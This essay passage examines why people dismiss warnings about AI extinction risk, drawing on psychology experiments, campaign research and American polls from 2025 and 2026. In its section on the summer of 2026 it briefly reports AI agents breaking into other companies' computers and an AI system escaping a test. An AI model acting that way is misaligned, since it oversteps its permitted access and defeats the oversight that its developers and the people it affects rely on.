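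Dissonance researchers have also defended the original theory. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* quotes a response to a New Yorker article. The response points out that Festinger and his co-authors expected a failed prediction to strengthen belief only when five conditions were met. The believer must be deeply convinced, must have acted on the belief in a way that is hard to undo, and must have the support of other believers. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it, and undeniable evidence against it must arrive.

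This defence of Festinger makes his theory less useful to PauseAI. A warning about AI is not undeniable evidence that a listener's children will die young, and few people have made a sacrifice for the belief that technology can be controlled. Under Festinger's conditions, we should therefore not expect a warning to make the average listener believe more strongly that everything will be fine.

The debate also shows how easily people can apply the theory to their opponents. In the same response, Harmon-Jones suggested that the New Yorker's writer had left out experts' objections because they did not suit her aim, as dissonance theory would predict. A commenter on LessWrong's *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* applied the theory to its inventor, Festinger, arguing that if Kelly is right, Festinger's prediction failed and he responded by distorting the evidence and spreading his theory with great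 success.

### Disliking the remedy

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed in 2014 that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike what others want to do about it, a tendency they called solution aversion. In one of their experiments, Americans read a scientific statement about how much the climate would warm this century, together with a proposed remedy. Only 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise as much as the statement claimed when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' agreement. But in another experiment, people who favoured strict gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

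A proposed remedy is not evidence about the climate, so a change of 33 percentage points looks like motivated thinking. But the explanation may be less emotional. If a text about warming recommends regulation, a Republican may infer that a political opponent wrote it and trust its science less. He could also be using the question to express his dislike of regulation, in which case his stated belief would have changed without any change in his view of the climate or his background assumptions.

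Solution aversion about AI doesn't depend on any of PauseAI's three beliefs. An investor might think machines are hard to control, distrust every politician and expect to die young, but still deny the risk because a pause in AI development would ruin him. Conversely, someone who has long disliked technology companies might accept the warning too easily because she already wanted the remedy.

This account predicts less denial among the general public than one might expect. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards even at the cost of slower development, so they seem not to object strongly to that remedy. A complete ban on more capable systems, or a treaty that let foreign inspectors into American data centres, could be much less popular. Solution aversion should therefore depend on which remedy the speaker proposes. PauseAI asks for a pause, so its members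 may meet more denial than someone who gives the same warning but asks only for better testing.

### Looking for someone else in control

Shepherd and Kay drew on the theory of compensatory control in their studies of trust in government. According to this theory, people who feel powerless look for order elsewhere because they dislike the idea that events are random. They might find that order in God or in a competent government.

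In 2008, Kay and colleagues reported the original experiment on belief in God. They asked some participants to recall a recent pleasant event they had no control over, and others to recall one they had total control over. They chose pleasant events so that a bad mood could not explain the results. Participants who had recalled a lack of control then believed more strongly in a God who controls events, but not in a God described only as a creator.

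The experiment had just nine people in each group. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues calculate in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019) that an experiment this small would have had at most a 17% chance of detecting an effect as large as later research suggests. It nevertheless inspired many others. Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues found in 2010 that people who felt less in control put more faith in human progress. In other experiments, a threat to people's sense of control made them more likely to believe in horoscopes and conspiracies.

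A 2015 review combined 55 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between threats to control and a preference for beliefs that make the world seem orderly. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder later found a probable coding error that had hidden signs that negative results were missing. Correcting for this reduced the correlation to about 0.19. They also ran seven experiments and found no evidence that the tasks usually used to lower people's sense of control do so.

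Hoogeveen and colleagues, who included Kay, then repeated the 2008 experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Recalling an uncontrollable event did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country. Dutch participants averaged 2.55 out of seven after recalling one, compared with 2.76 after recalling an event they had controlled. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20. The Dutch results were about five times more likely if the task had no effect than if it had the predicted effect, and the American results were eleven times more likely.

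However, the task also failed to make people feel less in control of their lives. One American recalled a neighbour secretly paying for dinner, which was outside his control but probably did not make him want a more orderly world. The replication is therefore strong evidence that this task does not work, but weaker evidence about people who do feel powerless. Americans who generally felt less in control did believe somewhat more in a controlling God, though the link was weak and did not appear in the Netherlands. The belief could also cause the feeling, since people who think God decides everything have a reason to feel less in control.

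A warning that AI could kill everyone might threaten a listener's beliefs enough to make her look for reassurance. If the theory is right, she should leave the conversation more confident that the government has AI under control. But the warning often includes the claim that nobody has it under control, which makes the government less reassuring. She might turn instead to God or to faith in progress, and the latter could even make her more enthusiastic about AI.

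A person can accept that AI is dangerous and still assume that someone will deal with it. PauseAI would find her just as hard to recruit as someone who called the scientists who give the warning cultists, but it would need to tell her something different. She might be moved by evidence that nobody is dealing with the danger, but not by more evidence that the danger exists.

### Weighing the evidence

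The last account explains people's responses without a defence mechanism. A listener starts with some estimate of the danger, considers how likely the warning would be if the danger were real and if it were not, and adjusts her estimate by the amount Bayes' rule gives.

Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that AI poses a real danger of extinction (all figures here are invented). She thinks experts would be 90% likely to warn about a real danger, but also 30% likely to warn if there were none, because experts can be wrong. Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 10, and experts would warn in 9 of them. In the other 990 there would be no danger, but experts would still warn in 297. Only 9 of the 306 warnings would be correct, so after hearing one she should put the chance of danger at 9/306, or about 2.9%.

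Her estimate has almost tripled, but she still thinks the experts are very probably wrong. She has given the warning exactly the weight her assumptions require, though someone who saw her shrug might think she was in denial.

Distrust reduces the effect of the warning. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the experts would give the warning whatever the facts, because they want money or attention. She should then expect a warning with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the danger is real, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is not. Her estimate after the warning is (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.65), or about 1.5%.

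The warning should also make her trust the experts less. Insincere experts would certainly have given it, but sincere ones would have done so only about 31% of the time (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3). The chance that they are insincere therefore rises from 50% to about 77% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.306)).

| Chance that the experts are insincere, before the warning | The same chance after the warning | Chance that the danger is real, after the warning |
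|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 45% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 77% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 97% | 1.1% |

In the example, a calm listener becomes more suspicious of the messenger simply because she already thought the message unlikely and insincerity fairly likely. Hostility to the messenger is therefore poor evidence of dissonance, which matters for the fourth premise. Her starting assumptions may be unfair to the scientists, but that would not show that she is defending herself against a painful truth.

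PauseAI's examples from real disasters are open to the same objection. It quotes an account in which survivors of the 11 September 2001 attacks waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers, and it claims that people in danger keep asking others what they think because they want to hear that everything is fine. Some of them probably do, but a person who sincerely wanted to know whether to leave would also ask her colleagues what had happened.

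Ordinary updating is a weaker explanation when people don't respond to repeated warnings. If the first listener, who trusts the experts' sincerity, heard three independent warnings, her estimate should rise from 1% to 2.9%, then to 8.3% and then to 21%. People who have heard many such warnings and have not changed their estimates must be treating the warnings as copies of one another, distrusting the speakers or not updating properly. Treating the warnings as copies is often sensible, because many people who warn about AI have read the same few books. It would be harder to justify if the new warnings came from researchers who had reached the conclusion separately, or who had something to lose by stating it.

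A warning against the speaker's own interest should count for more. If the listener thinks experts would have only a 5% chance of giving such a warning if there were no danger, one warning should raise her estimate of the probability of danger from 1% to about 15%. This is one reason campaigners so often mention the AI pioneers who have changed their minds.

### Why Bengio took so long

Yoshua Bengio, one of those pioneers, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In the interview that PauseAI quotes, he asks why he and Hinton hadn't thought about the danger earlier, and suggests that psychology played a part. He says it is hard to accept that decades of one's own work might be harmful, and adds, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it".

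Cognitive dissonance fits Bengio's account well. He describes a conflict between feeling good about his work and thinking that it might endanger humanity, and he dealt with the conflict by not thinking about it. His situation also resembles that of Festinger's students more than most listeners' does, because he had *acted* in a way that the warning called into question. But the belief at stake was about the value of his own work, which is not one of PauseAI's three, and he does not mention calling anyone a cultist or a fraud. His account therefore supports a version of the third and fourth premises, in which people avoid a subject that makes them feel bad about themselves. It does not support the claim that the three everyday beliefs are the obstacle.

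Solution aversion could also have played a part, since an obvious remedy was to slow down the research he had spent his career on. But his explanation is about his ego, not what anyone wanted him to do. Compensatory control fits worst, because he doesn't describe feeling powerless or turning to a higher authority.

The timing of Bengio's change of mind suggests that he was responding to new evidence in the ordinary way. In July 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other researchers had believed human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could come within a few years or decades. A researcher who expects a danger to arrive in a century has a fairly good reason not to spend much time on it. If Bengio had a strong need to protect his self-image, he should have resisted the new view longer, because it was worse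 for his ego than the old one.

Updating does not explain why he remembers not *wanting* to think about the risk. Both accounts may well be correct: he avoided the subject while it seemed remote and could no longer do so once the systems became impressive. But he gave his explanation after he had changed his mind. People who come to see a danger as serious need to explain why they missed it, and they are not always good at identifying why they acted as they did.

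Bengio's case also explains little about why other people disagree. Hinton and LeCun had as much reason as he did to feel proud of their work, but Hinton came to share his concern while LeCun remained a sceptic. Pride alone cannot explain why three people with such similar careers reached different conclusions. It is even less likely to explain the reaction of a nurse or a truck driver, who has no work in AI to defend.

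### Telling the accounts apart

More than one of these accounts can be true of the same person. A listener may estimate the danger correctly and be frightened by it, so her fear would not show that she was reasoning badly. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to vary one thing at a time and see what changes.

Researchers could test the fourth premise by adapting an experiment that Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper published in 1974. Zanna and Cooper gave people a harmless pill and told some of them that it would make them tense. These participants could blame the pill for any discomfort they felt after writing against their own view, and they changed their opinions less than the others did. In a study of AI warnings, researchers could tell half of the listeners that a noise in the room often makes people uneasy. If these listeners rejected the warning less often than the others, discomfort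 would probably be part of the reason people reject it. The original experiment had about ten people in each group, so a new one would need to be far larger.

To test the updating account, researchers need to ask people, before they hear the warning, how likely they think the danger is and how likely experts would be to warn about it if it were real and if it were not. Researchers can then calculate how much each person's estimate should change and compare that with how much it does.

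| Account | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Listeners reject the warning less when they can blame their unease on something else | Listeners who feel no unease reject it just as often |
| Solution aversion | The same warning convinces more people when it comes with a remedy they like | Changing the remedy makes no difference |
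| Compensatory control | Listeners who feel less in control after the warning put more faith in government, God or progress | They feel less in control, but their faith in all three stays the same or falls |
| Ordinary updating | Estimates move about as far as people's earlier answers imply | People who trust the experts do not move, or move the wrong way |

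## How the public has received warnings about AI

By 2025, some campaigners had concluded that talking about extinction was the wrong way to get the public to act on AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published that November, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three co-authors tried to explain why three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement. They argued that people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

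The first reason relies on terror management theory, so doubts about that theory's experiments also apply to it. The second is about the speed of AI progress. If some measure of AI's abilities doubled every four months, it would be 8 times as high after one year and 512 times as high after three. Someone who expected the first year's gain to repeat each year would predict that it would be only 22 times as high after three years. They might accept that AI is dangerous and still think there was plenty of time.

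The third reason comes from research on memory. In experiments in the 1970s, people remembered adjectives better if they had first considered whether the words described them. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people will not easily engage with a risk they cannot relate to themselves, such as swarms of nanomachines taking a person apart. That is plausible, but how well people remember adjectives is weak evidence of how they respond to such risks.

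Of these mechanisms, only the avoidance of death resembles PauseAI's argument that AI risk collides with everyday beliefs. A person could misjudge exponential growth, or find nanomachines too strange to picture, without holding any of the three beliefs PauseAI describes. Trippenbach and his co-authors also admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms affect how people respond to AI.

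### Jobs, children and extinction

In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A theme scored above zero if people picked its messages as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

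Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive themes, and existential risk had the lowest score. The paper's summary says this was true across all demographics, but in the detailed results existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

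This method can only rank messages. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 10%. The second could come last in the test despite being almost as effective. People were also predicting what would move them, which they may not know. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The winning theme might therefore not produce much action.

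In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet according to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. That is about as many as were concerned in the Seismic survey about the supposedly more relatable harms to jobs (57%) and relationships (60%).

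Their third source was Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when hundreds of experts signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but were very low even then. News about people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots led to far more searches for "AI suicide", and in August 2025 searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Search data are a poor measure of concern among people who were worried but typed something else, or who read the news and didn't need to search.

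Two of the paper's co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe the existential risk is real and want a public movement for regulation, so they had no obvious motive to make the warning look weak. But the Seismic Foundation promotes the strategy the paper recommends, which is to begin with everyday harms and build rules that also cover catastrophic ones.

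### Experiments on alarming messages

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effects of AI warnings on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in three experiments, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were still much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

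Average concern rose straight after people read these headlines, which suggests that people don't usually relieve the discomfort of a warning by rejecting it. A minority may still have reacted against the headlines. A headline is also a milder warning than an hour's conversation about whether one's children will grow up, and the rise in concern may not have lasted.

The best evidence for a backlash comes from research on climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer measured how strongly 97 students believed in a just world, where people generally get what they deserve. The students later read an article about global warming that ended either with devastating consequences or with ways human ingenuity might solve the problem. Students who read the hopeful ending generally became less sceptical about global warming, but firm believers in a just world became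 more sceptical after reading the dire one.

In a second experiment, 45 adults unscrambled sentences suggesting that the world was either just or unjust, then watched alarming videos about the climate. Those whose sentences suggested a just world were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

Like the collision argument, Feinberg and Willer's explanation is that a warning contradicts a comforting belief and is rejected by the people who hold that belief most firmly. The belief is different, but it is close to Janoff-Bulman's assumption that outcomes follow justice, and an extinction that kills blameless children would certainly violate it. But both studies were small, and the second relied on priming, in which researchers use subtle cues to activate an idea. Many well-known priming results have failed to replicate.

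A much larger climate experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) by Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, compared eleven ways of influencing 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most. None of the eleven increased the number of real trees that participants earned by doing a tedious task. Alarming messages may therefore be better at getting people to say something, which can take just a click, than at getting them to work for a cause.

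Health researchers have studied frightening messages for decades. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling over 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who received the message would score higher than one who did not about 58% of the time. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people what they could do about the danger and 0.21 when it did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired.

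Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a less encouraging conclusion two years earlier. They included only the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, and that measured behaviour. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to do something about it. One explanation comes from Kim Witte's influential extended parallel process model, in which frightened people who think they can reduce a danger try to do so, while those who think they can't try to reduce their fear instead, for example by denying the danger.

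Unlike a smoker, who can respond to a health warning by quitting, a nurse who hears a warning about AI cannot stop a company from training a model. If Witte is right, she might dismiss the warning because she feels helpless, whatever she believes about technology, leaders or her own future. PauseAI's habit of ending with an invitation to join makes sense on this view if listeners believe that joining would make a difference.

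### Worry in the autumn of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI, including its potential to end humanity. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, interviewed from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others.

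When Quinnipiac asked people whether AI in human hands or autonomous AI agents concerned them more, 52% chose AI in human hands and 33% chose autonomous agents. Many of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments using AI, which is compatible with the view that AI is a tool.

### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Most people wanted AI companies to slow down, but the share who wanted a pause depended on the question. Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% thought AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% preferred to continue because of the benefits. The table compares this with other polls, including the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times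 reported in October.

| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | Pause development, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing down would be a good or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | Development is too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Four options for what US companies should do | 47% slow down, 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated |

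In the CBS poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Quinnipiac's 30% is probably higher because its option was a temporary stop. Most respondents told CBS that the United States needs to develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose which was more important, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

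Milder remedies were more popular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% of respondents thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and almost as many supported independent safety standards. This fits solution aversion, but it doesn't show that anyone denied the danger because they disliked the remedy.

### How likely people think extinction is

Polls find that more people are concerned about a catastrophe than expect one. A person can be very concerned about an unlikely outcome, as a parent can be about a 2% chance that her child has a serious illness.

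In the Politico poll, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. News reports combined the three groups into about two-thirds of Americans. Only the first two groups, 37% in total, clearly think the danger is large, because "moderate" could mean anything from 1% to 50%. "Eventually" could also mean in ten years or in a thousand, so even someone who is almost certain might expect her children to grow old.

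In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October, a similar share, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. More people saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73%), eliminate many jobs (65%), leave people unable to make their own decisions (62%) or increase inequality (54%). Even so, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally.

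These figures are hard to reconcile with Coleman and colleagues' finding that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause this century was 5%. Some people who call a risk "high" may mean that it is high for something so terrible. Others may choose that answer to show that they dislike AI companies. Asking for a number would make the answers easier to compare, though people often have no number in mind.

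### Whether people think it matters most

Public worry about AI has been much higher than its salience, meaning how high people rank it among important problems. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, from 29 May to 3 June. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

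From these figures we can work out roughly how 100 voters would divide:

| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI is likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Do not say so | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7% of voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction named AI as a top issue (2 of 27), compared with about 5% of other voters (4 of 73). The figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or zero. Either way, expecting extinction made hardly any difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority. Most of the voters who named AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

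The other 25 may still care, though the headline says they "don't care". A voter who thinks that extinction is a century away, or that no politician can prevent it, may name the price of food instead. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had done it.

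In April 2026, Chapman University asked 1,221 American adults what they were afraid of. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, says that AI harming the political process ranked third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid of it, and that AI harming the economy ranked seventh. The report presents this as AI's first appearance in the top ten, but the university had not asked these questions before, so the ranking cannot show that people had become more afraid.

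By the midterm elections on 3 November, AI had become a campaign issue in some places. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz, describes AI and data centres as important topics in close races in Ohio and Michigan, and says some Republican candidates had distanced themselves from the White House over these issues. *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors*, from UA.News, reports that AI regulation came just after immigration and petrol prices among important issues in a September poll by Emerson College.

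Other polls put AI much lower. UA.News reports that when the Pew Research Center let people name issues in their own words, government ethics came second to the economy with 9%, so AI cannot have had more than that. An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that on election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. CBS News (2026) reported an exit poll with the same two issues at the top.

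AI had probably become more important to voters since June, because candidates do not usually break with their own party's president over something voters ignore. But these polls asked different questions, and voters who pick from a list can choose AI only if it is on the list. Much of the rise also seems to come from concern about data centres. EconoTimes mentions a poll in which 72% opposed having an AI data centre in their community. A noisy data centre nearby is the kind of personal reference point that Trippenbach and colleagues thought extinction lacked.

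### What changed between the two autumns

The contrast between the pessimism of November 2025 and the polls of September 2026 suggests that the public changed its mind. Over the summer, AI agents broke into other companies' computers, and in September the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports that AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight.

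The incidents may have given people the reference points they lacked. Trippenbach and his co-authors had explained that the 1983 television film *The Day After* changed opinions about nuclear war because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. It is easier to imagine an AI system escaping a test once one has done so. But nobody died in these incidents, so they are a much weaker reference point than Hiroshima.

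People may also have found the company leaders' warnings more convincing because slowing down would cost the companies money. About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it. Another 26% thought these statements were marketing, meant to make the products seem more powerful.

The timing fits neither explanation very well. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025. The figure was 53% in September, after the incidents and the leaders' warnings, so the large increase came before the summer. Worry about work may explain some of it, since 70% of respondents in the same March survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) expected AI to reduce the number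 of jobs.

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. However, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points with samples of this size.

Many Americans already supported caution before *From Catastrophic to Concrete* appeared in November 2025. In an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten humanity's future.

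The public may therefore have been receptive for years. Questions about daily life or society could miss a change in beliefs about extinction, so a proper test would need answers to the same question about extinction from before and after July 2026. But Trippenbach and his co-authors were explaining why people had not mobilised, and their own finding that around 60% were concerned about loss of control already suggested that disbelief was not the main reason.

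### What the polls mean for the collision argument

The polls weaken the fourth premise most, that people relieve their discomfort by rejecting the message or the messenger. Roughly three-quarters of Americans say the message concerns them, and only about a quarter dismiss the leaders' warnings as marketing. Some people reject the warning, possibly for the reason PauseAI gives, but they are a minority in these surveys.

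The polls also cast doubt on the first premise, that most people hold the three beliefs. Most people in the CBS poll worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, so they can't be confident that it is easy to control. This worry and the low trust in politicians and AI companies suggest that most Americans don't say they hold two of the three beliefs. The polls are less informative about the third, that one's own life will go on, because a person can be concerned about human survival and still expect to reach old age.

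No poll can settle the second premise, that the risk contradicts the beliefs. The polls also don't test the third, that the contradiction is uncomfortable. People who tell Quinnipiac they are "very concerned" may feel uneasy, or may simply think the subject is serious.

A defender of the argument can reply that someone inside Giddens's protective cocoon could tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival without changing any of her background assumptions. The low salience of AI as a public issue is consistent with this.

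PauseAI set out to explain why people reject the warning, but this reply means its argument must now explain why people who accept the warning do so little. Denial is one possible reason, but a worried person may instead have more urgent bills to pay, see no candidate who would act differently, or think that one more signature would change nothing. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would need to follow what people do as well as what they say. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest tracking donations to campaign groups and the groups' membership over time, which would at least show how many people are willing to give something up.

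## What changes for people who accept the risk

Someone who accepts that AI could end humanity may go on paying into a pension every month. Her stated belief has changed, but she still assumes she will grow old when she plans her life. Her feelings may not match her actions either. She might cancel the pension without dread, or lie awake at night and keep paying.

### Believing in a danger without feeling it

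In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for an automatic reaction that can conflict with what a person believes. One of her examples is a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe the glass will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but many still tremble. The sight of the drop sets off fear and an urge to retreat, and knowing that the glass is strong doesn't stop either.

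A person who accepts the risk from AI believes there is a danger, but her kitchen, her commute and her child's school timetable all set off the reactions that go with safety. A visitor on a glass walkway has the opposite mismatch, because she believes she is safe but reacts as if she were in danger. Her case also shows that an alief, or automatic reaction, can differ from a background assumption, since she relies on the glass to hold her despite her fear.

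In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, Levy argues that most people who say the world is about to end don't really believe it. He cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012, in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar would reset. Few of them seem to have lost sleep, visited their loved ones or taken out large loans they never expected to repay. Even among the Millerites, a nineteenth-century American movement that expected the Second Coming, Levy finds only a few, mostly anecdotal reports of people abandoning their businesses. He contrasts these groups with climate scientists, some of whom have decided not to have children. He thinks it is probably too soon to judge the experts who warn about AI.

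Levy infers from people's inaction that they don't believe what they say. On Gendler's account, the same people could believe it while their aliefs, which are automatic, habitual reactions, conflict with that belief. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that someone whose words and actions conflict in this way is somewhere between believing and not believing.

Inaction is evidence of disbelief only if a believer would have good reason to act differently. A large loan makes sense for someone who is sure the world will end in December, but someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of that within a decade would still have a 90% chance of having to repay it. If she puts aside $1,000 to spend in ten years, she has reason to value it as she would once have valued $900. She might save slightly less, but other people wouldn't notice the difference.

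The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described his own gap between believing in the risk and feeling it in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He recalls looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether he was supposed to think it would all turn into computing facilities. Recent AI systems made the danger feel more real to him, although he had expected such progress. He argues that people who can predict that new evidence will reasonably make them more worried should be more worried already.

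Suppose a woman puts the risk at 10% today. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that she will see far more capable systems by 2030, which would raise her estimate to 20%. Even if her estimate fell to zero in the other cases, her average future estimate would be 16% (0.8 × 20%), when it should equal her present 10%. Either her present figure is too low or she has misjudged how she will react. The argument does not apply if she expects her estimate to rise only because she panics, since panic is not evidence about the danger.

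### A double life under nuclear weapons

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962. Many told him they had stopped feeling anything soon after the explosion, although they could see what was happening around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing, and later applied the idea to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion. In *Indefensible Weapons* (1982), written with the legal scholar Richard Falk, he described such people as living a double life, in which they knew a war could destroy everything within moments but carried on as though no such danger existed.

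Numbing protected the survivors from horrors they had seen, but someone in Ohio who felt little about nuclear war may not have been suppressing anything. She may never have felt much about it, or she may have seen no point in dwelling on a danger she could not reduce. An interviewer would find it hard to tell these cases apart. Economists could still look at how much people saved to test whether they carried on as though there were no danger.

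The economist Joel Slemrod proposed that when the threat of catastrophe grows, people plan for a shorter future and so become less willing to put off spending. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) added measures of the threat to a standard equation for predicting how much Americans saved in the decades after the Second World War. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets to show how close it thinks the world is to destruction. Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater. But the clock moved only 11 times between 1947 and 1984, and taxes, pensions and inflation also changed a great deal over those years, so the match could be a coincidence.

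Slemrod then compared 19 rich countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990). Where the share of people who thought a world war was likely was ten percentage points higher, the private saving rate tended to be 4.1 points lower.

That effect is too large to believe. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, cite Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 thought there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years, compared with 29% in 1989. If the cross-country figure applied to this drop in fear, Americans would have saved over nine percentage points more of their income in 1989 (2.3 × 4.1), but they saved a slightly smaller share than in 1983. The more fearful countries probably also differed in other ways that affect saving.

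Russett and Slemrod studied individuals instead, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who reported more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than running them down, and planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. Both findings held after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. This is the best of these studies, but it cannot show that the fear caused the lower saving. A person with money troubles that the survey missed might be both gloomier about the world and unable to save.

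A reminder of one's own death may have the opposite effect. In two experiments reported in *Saving Can Save from Death Anxiety* (Zaleskiewicz, Gasiorowska and Kesebir, 2013), one in Poland and one in the United States, thoughts of death led people to put more money into savings. In another experiment, 120 Polish adults listed five good things about fine weather, about spending a windfall or about saving it, then completed a 12-point questionnaire on fear of death. The average fear score was 7.08 after thinking about the weather, 5.78 after thinking about spending and 4.64 after thinking about saving.

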